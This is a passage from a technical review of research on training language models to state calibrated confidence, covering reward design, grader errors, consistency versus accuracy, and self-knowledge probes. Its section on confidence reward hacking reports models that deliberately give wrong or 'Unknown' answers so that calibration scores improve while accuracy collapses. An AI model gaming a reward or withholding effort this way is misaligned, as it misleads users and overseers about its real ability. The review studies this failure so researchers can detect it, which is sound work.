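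The collapse on DeepMath goes beyond that prediction, because a model trained for correctness alone gets 53% of the easy DeepMath problems right. The model's low starting accuracy may explain the collapse. Before reinforcement learning, it solved only 16% of the DeepMath problems, and no more than 20% at any level of difficulty, while its average confidence was 93%. With $k=2$, attempting such problems loses points on average, whatever confidence the model states. A model that stops trying early in training also produces no right answers to reinforce, so it never becomes accurate enough to gain points by trying. On BigMath, the same model started with 45% of the easy problems right, and it probably solved many of them often enough to gain points by trying and stating its confidence honestly.

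Doubling the Brier penalty did no visible harm on BigMath or the original HotpotQA, and the log score lowered performance by only one point on HotpotQA. A log score with a weight of about 0.19 did no harm on any of the four datasets. Tan and colleagues chose that weight so that a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every confidence the model could state.

The other two models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B, also lost nearly all their right answers on HotpotQA-Modified when trained with the Brier or log score alone. With $k=2$, accuracy was 37% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma, compared with 44% and 40% when the reward was correctness alone. Combining correctness with the log score lowered Qwen's accuracy further, to 33%. Gemma's accuracy with this combination was 42%, even though the reward has the higher break-even point, so training evidently doesn't always find the response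 with the highest reward.

On DeepMath, Qwen 3 4B reached its highest accuracy, 79%, when the reward combined correctness with the log score, compared with 45% when it used correctness alone. Tan and colleagues attribute the irregular results in that experiment to the many responses in an invalid format, so this result is not evidence that the log score improves mathematical ability.

### Good calibration and withheld effort

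Confidence reward hacking can make every usual measure of confidence look better. These are the scores of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA-Modified, with all difficulty levels combined.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=1$ (RLCR) | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=2$ | 28.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.89 |
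| Correctness and log score | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 |

The model trained with the log score has the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC, but it gets fewer than one question in ten right. Deliberate errors are easy to recognize, so a model that deliberately answers most questions wrong can separate its wrong answers from its right ones almost perfectly. Its low accuracy shows up in the average RLCR reward (accuracy minus the Brier score), which is 0.05 for the log-score model and 0.21 for the RLCR model.

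The model trained for correctness alone attempts the questions, but its stated confidence is almost unrelated to whether its answers are right. When the log-score model answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, that confidence may be accurate, because "Unknown" is a wrong answer. But a user can't tell from it that an honest attempt might have been right 30% of the time.

Calibration measures can therefore reveal an uninformative confidence number, but detecting withheld effort requires comparing accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness. Overall accuracy may not be enough. Tan and colleagues warn that it can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions. On BigMath, the log score lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on easy problems, 5.6 on medium ones and 4.8 on hard ones.

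Even RLCR gives a model little reward for attempting a question it is very unlikely to get right. An answer with a 5% chance of being correct, stated with 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average, compared with 0.05 under RLVR. Tan and colleagues used another language model to judge how often Qwen 3 4B declined to answer the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions.

| Training reward | Declined to answer | Accuracy |
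|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 11.4% |
| Correctness only | 6% | 21.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=1$ (RLCR) | 25% | 18.9% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=2$ | 53% | 13.8% |
| Correctness and log score | 66% | 10.5% |

The RLCR model declined about as often as the untrained model and was 2.4 points less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone.

Refusing to answer may be better here, since the prompt lacks both necessary paragraphs. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say with full confidence that it lacks the information, or guess and state a confidence near zero. They also describe how to deliberately build refusals into the reward. The developer picks a level $\tau$ and subtracts the constant $f(\tau)$ from the reward for right answers and $g(\tau)$ from the reward for wrong ones. Best effort then holds above $\tau$ but not below it.

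But when this change is applied to the RLCR reward, refusing earns more than an honest attempt until $p$ reaches $2\tau$, not $\tau$, because an honest attempt earns $(p-\tau)^2$ and a deliberate error earns $\tau^2$. A developer who wants refusals below a 30% chance of success would have to set $\tau$ to 0.15.

### Rewards that lean towards caution or boldness

A model in training never states exactly the right confidence, and rewards that meet all three conditions can still differ in how they treat mistakes in each direction. Under RLCR, a confidence that is 0.2 too high costs as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues constructed other rewards by moving weight between the thresholds of the quiz. With a parameter $m > 0$, their weights are proportional to

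$$\frac{1-t}{1+mt} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1-t}{1+m(1-t)}$$

The first formula moves weight to low thresholds, so it penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence. The second moves weight to high thresholds, so it penalizes overconfidence more. Both approach RLCR as $m$ approaches 0. For very large $m$, the first approaches the correctness-only reward, and the second approaches equal weights for all thresholds.

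If a model is right 70% of the time, stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers its expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. With equal weights, the reductions are 0.13 for stating 0.9 and 0.05 for stating 0.5. With the first formula and $m=4$, they are 0.018 and 0.024.

The next table shows average confidence minus accuracy after training, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

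| Reward | Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | Qwen 2.5 3B, HotpotQA-Modified | Qwen 3 4B, HotpotQA-Modified | Gemma 4 E2B, HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +32 | +55 | +38 | +59 |
| Towards overconfidence, $m=1000$ | +18 | +23 | +33 | +39 |
| Towards overconfidence, $m=4$ | +4 | +1 | +21 | +9 |
| RLCR | +2 | +6 | +15 | −6 |
| Towards underconfidence, $m=4$ | −4 | +6 | +16 | +2 |
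| Equal weights | +1 | +5 | +18 | +2 |

Tan and colleagues see the expected trend from overconfidence to underconfidence. Most of it comes from the first two rows, where the reward depends little or not at all on confidence. The last three rows follow no consistent order, and equal weights left Qwen 3 4B slightly more overconfident than RLCR did. The choice among moderate rewards seems to matter less than the model and the dataset.

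The choice of weights can affect accuracy, however. Equal weights meet all three conditions, but Qwen 2.5 3B solved only 26% of the DeepMath problems with them, compared with 41% under RLCR. When $p$ is small, an honest attempt earns only about half as much reward with equal weights as under RLCR, and that may have been too little to keep the model attempting problems.

### Errors in the grader

A reward can meet all three conditions and still teach the wrong confidence if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones. The confidence that earns the most is then the probability of a favourable mark:

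$$q = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

If the grader rejects one right answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, a model that is right 90% of the time learns to state a confidence of 0.81.

Such errors are likely with simple checks. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required the answer to match the reference text exactly, so a correct answer can fail because it includes a middle name. Tan and colleagues accepted an answer if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was above 0.7. "The 1996 Summer Olympics" would pass when the right answer is "the 1992 Summer Olympics", because three of the four words match. For mathematics, they used a program that compares the final answers, and they tried to remove multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from DeepMath, partly because the reference answers were inconsistently formatted.

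Testing with the same grader hides the error. The model that states 0.81 gets a favourable mark 81% of the time, so its ECE is zero, although it is underconfident about the truth. Detecting this requires checking a sample of the answers by a more reliable method.

If the mistakes follow a pattern, a model can learn it. It might state lower confidence for names with several spellings, even when it has the right person. Tan and colleagues' prompt encourages this by telling Qwen 3 and Gemma to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" when they analyse their uncertainty.

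## Whether trained confidence tracks accuracy or consistency

Even a model trained with a perfect grader has no grade for a new answer, so it has to base its confidence on something else. It might rely on a learned estimate of how often it gets similar questions right, or on how strongly it favours one answer over the others. To distinguish these possibilities, Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency.

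Accuracy is, as before, the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency is $1 - H(p)/\log M$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. The table shows accuracy and consistency for four questions with four options each. On the last question, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a wrong option.

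| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.017 | 0.95, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.82 |

The last two rows have the same consistency and differ only in which option is right. Accuracy and consistency are therefore furthest apart on questions that a model reliably gets wrong.

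### Training on some topics, testing on others

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical examination set MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems that Yax and colleagues generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a version with four options and one with ten. Yax and colleagues used about 90% of the questions for training and tested the models on whole topics left out of the training set: computer science, history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin from MedMCQA; and multiplication by a one-digit number from the arithmetic set. They chose these topics so that the models were about equally accurate on the training and test questions.

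The researchers gave each model LoRA adapters and a linear probe on the output of its last layer. The prompt contained the question and its options but asked for the chance of being right instead of an answer. Training minimized the squared error between the probe's output and the original model's accuracy. The adapted model could no longer answer questions, so they used it only to predict how well the original would do.

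Before training, the percentages the models wrote had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model and dataset. But the change from written numbers to a probe may account for part of the gain. Instruction-tuned models also received the prompt as plain text, without their usual chat format, which may have made their written numbers worse. Fitting a probe to each original model, without adapters, would have been a closer comparison.

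### High confidence in reliable errors

After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on MedMCQA, its confidence on the test topics correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Its confidence was high on questions it reliably got right, lower on those it got right only some of the time, and high again on many it reliably got wrong. Confidence never fell below 0.25, the chance level, although accuracy did on many questions. Most of the other models showed the same pattern on MedMCQA and MMLU-Pro.

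A U-shape is what one should expect if consistency is the only useful information a model has on an unfamiliar topic. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then the average accuracy of all questions with the same consistency:

$$q = \mathbb{E}[\,\text{accuracy} \mid \text{consistency}\,]$$

In the earlier example, where a hundred answers never vary and eighty are right, this confidence is 0.8 for every question, which is far too high for the twenty wrong answers. A confidence below chance would make sense only if the model could detect that it was favouring a wrong option. So training did teach the models to estimate accuracy, but on these topics they seem to have estimated it mainly from consistency.

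The result was reversed on arithmetic. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the four-option version, its confidence on the held-out multiplications correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how similar the held-out questions were to the training set. Multiplying by one digit is a new category, but it is close to the additions and longer multiplications in the training set, whereas ophthalmology is a different subject from surgery.

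### Testing every model on every dataset

To check this explanation, they tested the models from each training set on all five datasets. They measured which quantity the confidence followed more closely by

$$\Delta r = r(\text{confidence}, \text{accuracy}) - r(\text{confidence}, \text{consistency})$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. A positive value means that confidence is closer to a straight-line relationship with accuracy, and a negative value that it is closer to one with consistency.

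They also retrained all the models with the probe halfway through the network. A probe at the last layer might pick up consistency merely because that layer's output directly determines the probabilities of the options.

| Training questions | Test questions | $\Delta r$, probe at the end | $\Delta r$, probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | New topics, same dataset | −0.12 | −0.13 |
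| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Arithmetic | New arithmetic, same number of options | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic | New arithmetic, four or ten options | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |

With the probe at the end, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency everywhere else. Models trained on examination questions tracked consistency even on arithmetic, so the arithmetic questions alone don't explain the difference. With the probe in the middle, confidence still tracked consistency on the examination questions, so the probe's position next to the answer can't explain that result. But confidence on arithmetic now tracked accuracy only slightly more closely than consistency, and the average correlation with accuracy on the test topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

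Yax and colleagues then looked at individual questions. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that similar texts get similar vectors, to measure how far each test question was from its 100 nearest training questions. They compared this distance with

$$\Delta e = |\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy}| - |\text{confidence} - \text{consistency}|$$

averaging confidence, accuracy and consistency over all the models first. The more distant the question, the closer confidence was to consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between distance and $\Delta e$.

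They describe a steady trend for every training set, but arithmetic may account for much of the correlation. Arithmetic supplied 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions, which are close to the arithmetic training questions and far from the rest. With the probe in the middle, where confidence no longer favoured accuracy on arithmetic, the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. It is therefore uncertain how gradually the change happens within an ordinary subject.

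### What the models learned first

Confidence came to follow consistency early in training on every dataset. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, further training made confidence match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but it still followed consistency on the test topics. The models had evidently memorized how well they did on particular questions. For this analysis, the models trained on the MedMCQA questions eight times instead of once. On arithmetic, confidence switched to following accuracy almost immediately, including on the test problems.

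A success rate for each topic can't explain the correlation of 0.99 in arithmetic, since all the test problems belong to one category and would get the same number. The model might have learned a more detailed record, such as its accuracy for numbers of different lengths. Or the adapters, after training on 108,000 problems, might have learned to do the arithmetic better than the original model. The adapted model could then work out which option was right and estimate how much probability the original gave it. In that case, it would have recognized confident errors by using new knowledge of arithmetic, which would be useless in medicine. Yax and colleagues did not test this possibility.

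### Self-knowledge or a learned track record

Yax and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because a model facing a new question has access only to what it has learned, not to the truth. Its training text contains falsehoods, so it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the two may produce the same internal signal. But on any question the model can use how concentrated its answers are, and if it is competent, the answer it strongly favours is usually right. Consistency is therefore its best general guide to correctness. Yax and colleagues call this first-person metacognition, where metacognition means knowledge about one's own knowledge.

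By contrast, a record of past accuracy exists only for questions like those the model has already been marked on. An outsider who saw the same marks could compile the same record, so they call its use third-person metacognition. They also see a parallel in human perception. Caziot and Mamassian (2021) found in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* that people's confidence followed self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

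An earlier experiment supports the idea that consistency transfers better. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups, which is low when the answers agree. They trained one linear probe to predict whether this entropy was high and another to predict whether the answer was right, then used both to detect wrong answers. On familiar tasks the two probes did about equally well. On unfamiliar tasks the entropy probe had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, even though training it did not require knowing the correct answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the accuracy probe may have learned which subjects the model was good at.

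However, confidence can correlate with consistency without being based on the model's internal state. Difficult questions tend to produce both inconsistent answers and errors, so a score for how difficult a question looks would correlate with both consistency and accuracy. It could easily correlate more with consistency, because accuracy also depends on whether the favoured option is correct. A negative $\Delta r$ is therefore compatible with confidence based only on how difficult the question looks. Ghosh and colleagues' classifier, which used only word statistics, could also predict to some extent whether a model's answers would disagree.

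The correlation of 0.94 on new medical topics seems high if the adapted model was only judging how hard the questions looked. The adapted model also contains the original's weights, so it could predict which option the original would favour and how strongly. But Yax and colleagues neither trained an outside predictor on the same questions nor altered the model's certainty to see whether its confidence changed too. Kossen and colleagues changed a model's certainty by adding a passage that contained the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimate also fell. But an outside predictor with access to the passage would also have predicted more consistent answers.

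Even if confidence reflects the model's own state, that state may not be consistency. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence, without training them in calibration. The models then decided separately whether to commit to each answer by giving it to a user or to say "I don't know". In nearly every comparison, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by up to 0.26 in AUROC. The temperature-scaled option probabilities predicted both about equally well, and predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Yax and colleagues suggest that commitment may be comparable to self-consistency, but they compute consistency from the option probabilities, which behaved differently from stated confidence in Kumaran's experiments. A probe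 that tracks consistency is therefore weak evidence about the confidence a model would state.

### Errors held with full conviction

If a model's confidence follows consistency on unfamiliar topics, it is highest for errors the model repeats consistently, which are some of the errors that most need a warning. Rescaling can lower confidence in these errors, but it also lowers confidence in equally consistent correct answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives an idea of how common such errors can be. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's answers reached an agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. That percentage is only a rough guide, because the runs came from students on a graduate course who, as a later paper on repeated sampling points out, did not log the exact model versions.

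Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors "may not be detectable from the inside". *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) offers some support. In three open models, hidden states were not clearly more sensitive to small perturbations for overconfident errors than for confident correct answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected errors that a model repeated in all fifteen samples and measured how well several detectors separated these errors from correct answers. The ranges in the table cover four models and two sets of factual questions.

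| Detector | AUROC, errors repeated every time | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over answer meanings | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The entropy score was near chance or worse, as it had to be for errors that never vary. The probes were clearly better, so the hidden states contained information besides consistency that helped identify these errors. That counts against a strict reading of Yax and colleagues' conclusion, though the conditions were more favourable because the probes had access to the written answer and Tan, Sun and colleagues trained them specifically on repeated errors. The probes may also have picked up signs of a difficult question rather than doubt about the answer. Adding a second model's hidden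 states improved every probe, so the first model's states did not contain all the available information.

Some confident errors occur even though the model contains the correct answer, so they are not false beliefs. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of wrong answers to such questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Better training might teach the model to use the correct answer when setting its confidence. A false belief with no competing knowledge in the model has to be corrected from an outside source, such as a reference work or an answer key.

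### Written reasoning and reinforcement learning

Yax and colleagues used 4-bit models, which store each weight at reduced precision, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning, so the results may not carry over to large models that reason at length.

Reasoning could make consistency less useful for finding errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights. For each question he measured the chance that two wrong answers are the same. If $n$ of the sampled answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, this is

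$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Reasoning raised the average of $C$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA. It also raised the average in all nine comparisons limited to questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. Reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The models therefore made fewer mistakes with reasoning, but the remaining mistakes looked more like firmly held beliefs.

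No published study seems to have repeated Yax and colleagues' comparison after reinforcement learning with a calibration reward. In theory the result should be similar, because the Brier reward and their squared error have the same optimum, so a model that can use only consistency should make the same prediction under either. But reinforcement learning also changes the model's answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that settings that made a model's outputs less varied also increased its overconfidence.

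A few results come close to the missing test. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence correlated more strongly with agreement among answers outside mathematics than within it. This resembles the finding that confidence follows consistency further from the training data, since mathematics is a common subject for RLVR. But the correlation doesn't show whether stated confidence follows accuracy more closely in mathematics. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model gave low confidence to most of its errors, but the figure combines errors that the model always repeats with errors that vary from sample to sample.

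*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to make consistency a better sign of accuracy. Its reward favours correct answers that agree with the other samples, and penalizes consistent wrong answers more than scattered ones. This would push a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" nine times out of ten to vary its answer. The reward needs an answer key, however, so it acts directly only on the training questions. One could test whether the effect extends further by sampling repeatedly on unfamiliar topics and counting how often the model still gives the same wrong answer every time.

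## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider

If a model's confidence follows its own consistency, the model may be using privileged knowledge, which an outside observer cannot recover. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares privileged access to hunger, which people feel without having to observe their own behaviour. It also describes a model that only appears to have such access. The model can identify the sampling temperature at which it wrote a sentence, but a different model given the same prompt and sentence can do this equally well, because the style of the text reveals the temperature.

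Researchers can make the same comparison for errors. They mark one model's answers right or wrong and train two predictors on the marks, one that uses the model itself and one that uses a different model. If the first finds the errors more reliably, the model has information that the other lacks. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, describe a model's hidden state after a question as a combination of two parts:

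$$h \approx z_{\text{public}} \oplus z_{\text{private}}$$

The public part covers what any model can work out from the question, such as its topic and how hard it looks. The private part is specific to one model, such as whether it recalled a fact. If the two predictors do equally well, that suggests both rely on the public part. For example, if every model rates a question about an obscure medieval bishop as hard, each can predict that the others will probably get it wrong.

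### Two large models predict each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test on MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B wrote free-form answers, and a judge model with access to the answer key marked them. Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own answers and the other model's were right. The two models have the same number of layers and the same hidden size, so fine-tuning should work about equally well on both. In one version the predictor had only the question, and in the other it also had the answer. Accuracy in the table is the share of answers the predictor correctly classified as right or wrong.

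| Predictor | Answers from | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

In both versions, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did. Its lead was large when the answers were visible, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 78.3% for Llama, and a predictor that can produce the right answer can check whether Llama gave it.

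Hiding the answer removes this advantage, and the two models then predicted Llama's errors about equally well. Their accuracies in that version are uninformative, since always predicting that Llama is right would also score about 78%. But their AUROCs are well above chance, so both models had learned something about which questions Llama gets wrong.

Qwen predicted its own errors from the question alone better than Llama did, by 0.031 in AUROC, while Llama was 0.006 behind Qwen at predicting Llama's errors. Averaging the two differences cancels the gap in the models' general strength as predictors and leaves self-prediction ahead by about 0.013. The same calculation gives 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Qwen3-8B, and 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B paired with Llama3.1-8B. All three leads are tiny, and Xiao and colleagues report no error margins for them.

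They also compared how well five smaller models predict correctness without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of every model's correctness, but its AUROC was lower on its own answers (0.794) than on those of the other four (0.819 to 0.844).

### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If predicting errors takes little self-knowledge, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues trained a general predictor by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, with the model's name in each example. They also trained eight specialist predictors, each on one model's graded answers. On MMLU, the general predictor beat the specialists on all eight models, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC and 2.2 percentage points in accuracy.

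One specialist, Qwen3-8B trained to predict whether its own answers were correct, reached an AUROC of 0.835, while the general predictor reached 0.867 on the same answers. The general predictor had an advantage because it learned from as many graded answers as all eight specialists combined. But most of those answers came from other models, and they still helped it predict whether Qwen3-8B was correct.

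The general predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in the predictor's training data. It reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specialist trained on Phi's own record. In a version that used only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the models' names lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned, such as which questions are hard and which options are wrong, evidently applied to all the models.

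The general predictor transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. On TriviaQA, the general predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105 against 0.023. Fitting a rescaling curve on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

### When two models fail on the same questions

Ashuach and colleagues argue that a model can have privileged knowledge of its own errors even when a probe on another model's hidden states predicts those errors as well as a probe on its own. Suppose two models each have a private signal of whether they can recall a fact, and they are both right or both wrong on 80 out of 100 questions. A probe on the second model's hidden states can use that model's signal to predict the first model's errors, and the prediction will be right on those 80 questions. The outside probe does well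 because the two models know mostly the same facts, not because it has access to the first model's signal.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. On average, two of these models agreed in this sense on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical problems. For each model, the researchers compared a self-probe with probes on the other two models and on an embedding model. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything.

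On the full test sets, only Gemma's self-probe led consistently on factual questions, by about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so its lead may come from generally better representations of the questions. No model's self-probe led reliably on mathematics.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They kept the probes trained on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the other model's signal. The self-probes were now ahead for all three models on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

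$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

The difference in AUROC is smaller. In a repeat of the comparison with the larger Qwen3-32B as an additional outside source, the three original models had leads of 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine leads were statistically significant. Qwen3-32B's self-probe had significant leads on two of the factual datasets and none on the third.

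All the probes did badly on these questions. The published leads and percentages imply that the self-probes of the three original models had AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test sets. Ashuach and colleagues expected a drop, since models tend to disagree on questions at the edge of their knowledge, where success is harder to predict. Some outside probes seem to have scored slightly below 0.5. This would happen if they relied on the other model's private signal, which is misleading whenever the two models disagree.

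Part of the self-probes' lead may therefore come from signals that mislead the outside probes. That would still be evidence of privileged knowledge, because a signal can mislead in this way only if it is specific to one model. But the lead on disagreements overstates the benefit of using a self-probe, since self-probes had no lead on the full test sets for two of the three models.

### Recalling facts and solving problems

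The self-probes' lead on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the recall of facts, which differs between models and builds up over the layers. The early layers mostly encode the wording of the question, which is the same for every model.

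They found no such pattern in mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the lead stayed near zero at every depth. On GSM1K, a set of school problems, the outside probes were usually ahead, though each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 problems. Ashuach and colleagues infer that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. However, their probes used only the model's state before it began its solution, so the experiment could not detect private information that a model may have after making a mistake partway through.

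For factual questions, much of the signal came from the names and nouns in the question. Ashuach and colleagues removed all the other words, put the names and nouns into a standard sentence, and trained new probes on the target model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K they fell to chance, because words such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard the arithmetic is.

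Other experiments suggest that hidden states contain more about the question than about the model's chances of answering it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes could predict how hard people find a problem (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) better than how often the model solves it (0.40 to 0.64). *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) concludes that, after controlling for clues in the question, the model's own contribution to predicting hallucinations is much smaller than earlier work reported.

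A stricter test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't help tell them apart. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for models that pass their input through the same layers several times. A predictor that used token probabilities and features of the question picked the right answer in 52% of 73 pairs, and adding hidden states raised this to 69%. But in a second set of pairs, the right response usually reached its final answer later than the wrong one. The hidden states may therefore show how far a response has progressed, which an outsider could also learn from the full text.

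### Predicting behaviour

Researchers have also tested whether a model can predict its own behavior, correct or not, better than an outsider can. In 2024, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own outputs, and these models did better than other models trained to predict the same outputs. Singh and colleagues note that a model could do this by silently working out its response and then reading off the property. Lindsey mentions another explanation, which is that models are better at predicting the outputs of similar models, and a model is most similar to itself.

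In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no advantage for models in predicting whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own responses. In one example of such an edit, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict such effects on themselves and on each other, with 23,944 examples each time. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

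Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, but only for prompts that contained a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile. Alternatively, they suggest, a model may have to learn its general habits from the examples before it can learn to use private information, and learning those habits takes longer when the prompts are more varied.

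In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) did find that models have an advantage in explaining their own answers. They had models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. A second model then predicted what the first would answer for a slightly different patient, using either the first model's explanation or one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

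The models' own explanations removed a net 30% to 36% of the second model's prediction errors, depending on the model family. This was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the outsiders' explanations removed. Some of this lead may come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had a lead of 1.7 points.

A model's record can be more useful to an outsider than to the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict how they would behave in new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outsider, reached 0.28 when it predicted the models' behaviour from the same histories.

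None of these results concerns correctness, and a model's privileged knowledge should, if anything, be easier to find for its behaviour than for its correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model computes its own decision to refuse, so its hidden states must contain that decision. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the hidden states need not contain that information. In that paper's experiments, using hidden states to predict whether a model would refuse or make something up gave a gain of 7.4 percentage points over the best predictor that used only the prompt. For correctness, the gain was 2.4 points, which was within the noise.

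### What calibration training can use

The general predictor, trained mostly on other models' records, ranked Qwen3-8B's answers better than Qwen3-8B did after training on its own records. A model could therefore learn to state a useful confidence without any self-knowledge. Good calibration on mathematical problems is especially weak evidence of self-knowledge, since outside probes predicted success on those problems at least as well as self-probes.

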